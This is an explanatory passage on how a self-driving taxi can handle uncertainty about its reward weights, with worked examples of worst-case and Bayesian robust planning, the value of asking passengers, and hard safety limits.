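P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the driving it produces there)

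A larger β means a more careful designer. Suppose she writes a weight of 7 for the airport trip. The car drives Careful, but it would do the same with any weight above 5, so her choice of 7 is weak evidence that the right weight is 7 rather than another weight in that range. Now suppose roadworks make Careful take 36 minutes instead of 30. The best choice is then Fast for a weight between 5 and 6, Moderate between 6 and 10, and Careful above 10. A car that took the 7 literally would drive Moderate, but one that treated it as evidence would be uncertain which of the three the designer wanted.

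Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The agent avoided a dangerous kind of ground that was missing from the designer's test maps, because the written reward gave no information about it. But most unfamiliar things on a road are harmless, and a car that plans this way could refuse to drive over a new kind of road marking.

In 2020, Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed a compromise called Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning. It scores a policy by a blend of its average performance over all the candidate rewards and its average over those under which it does worst. The engineer chooses the blend and how large a share counts as the worst.

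Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the weight is 2 and a 10 percent chance that it is 8. Fast then has an average loss of 25.2 overall and 36 in the worst tenth of cases, and an equal blend of the two is 30.6. Careful has a loss of 30 in every case, so the car drives Careful. If the engineer uses the worst fifth instead, Fast's average loss there is 30, the blend falls to 27.6, and the car drives Fast. This improves on the pure worst-case rule because a very unlikely weight no longer determines the choice by itself. But the engineer is again choosing a number that determines how much risk the car takes, much as she would if she set the collision penalty by hand.

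Bayesian methods, like the pooled learners, can go wrong when passengers want different things. If a firm assumes that all its passengers share one weight, but half choose Careful and half choose Fast, the car's estimate will settle on a weight of 5. After a million trips, the car will have almost none of the uncertainty that would make it act cautiously or ask, even though it is wrong about every passenger. The firm has to keep separate probabilities for each passenger, and start each new passenger with the distribution of weights it has found among the others.

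### When is a question worth asking?

The car can also ask the passenger. If the two weights are equally likely, its lowest average cost without asking is 30. If it finds out the weight first, it drives Fast for a cost of 24 or Careful for a cost of 30, an average of 27. A truthful answer is therefore worth 3 minutes, and the car should ask if the passenger's time and annoyance amount to less than that.

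If she gives the right answer only 75 percent of the time, perhaps because she finds small risks hard to judge, the value of asking falls to 1.5 minutes. It also falls if the car already has evidence of her priorities. After she has picked Fast once from the menu, even a perfectly reliable answer is worth only about 1.4 minutes. But one answer can be used for many trips. If she takes the taxi 50 times a year and her priorities stay the same, the original 3 minutes become 150. A long questionnaire when she signs up may therefore be more worthwhile than a short question on each trip, although the car would still have to ask on the day whether she is in a hurry.

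Villin and colleagues' requests for demonstrations and Drago and colleagues' comparisons both occur during training, so neither method needs a way to judge whether a question is worth interrupting a passenger. An answer of "incomparable" could still be useful to the firm, because it may mean that the passenger has no settled exchange rate between the goals.

Instead of asking, the car could propose Fast and let the passenger overrule it. If she accepts when her weight is 2 and switches to Careful when it is 8, the average cost is again 27. The car gains 3 minutes by offering her this choice, but only because it is uncertain of the weight. It has to tell her the collision rates, however, because she can't judge them from the ride.

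In an emergency there is no time for any of this. In the nuTonomy test where two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, the car would have reached them in about 1.3 seconds. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the car does when it cannot tell which goal is intended and has no time to ask.

The usual answer is that the car should do something cautious, but what counts as cautious depends on the goals. When CoCoRL found no policy it could certify as safe, the car stopped before the junction. Stopping is sensible at a quiet junction but dangerous on a motorway. Careful driving protects a passenger from collisions, but if she is on her way to hospital, the extra ten minutes may be the greater danger.

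Settling part of the goal in advance can limit the problem. A planner can discard every manoeuvre that leaves the car without a safe way to continue, and use the uncertain reward only to choose among the rest. The firm could do something similar by applying its limit of one collision per 1,000 trips to each passenger separately, with no coin tosses. This rules out Fast, leaving Careful and Moderate. Without an answer, the car drives Careful, at a cost of 30. With an answer, it drives Moderate for a passenger whose weight is 2, which lowers the average cost to 29. The limit reduces the value of asking from 3 minutes to 1, so the car loses less when it can't ask.
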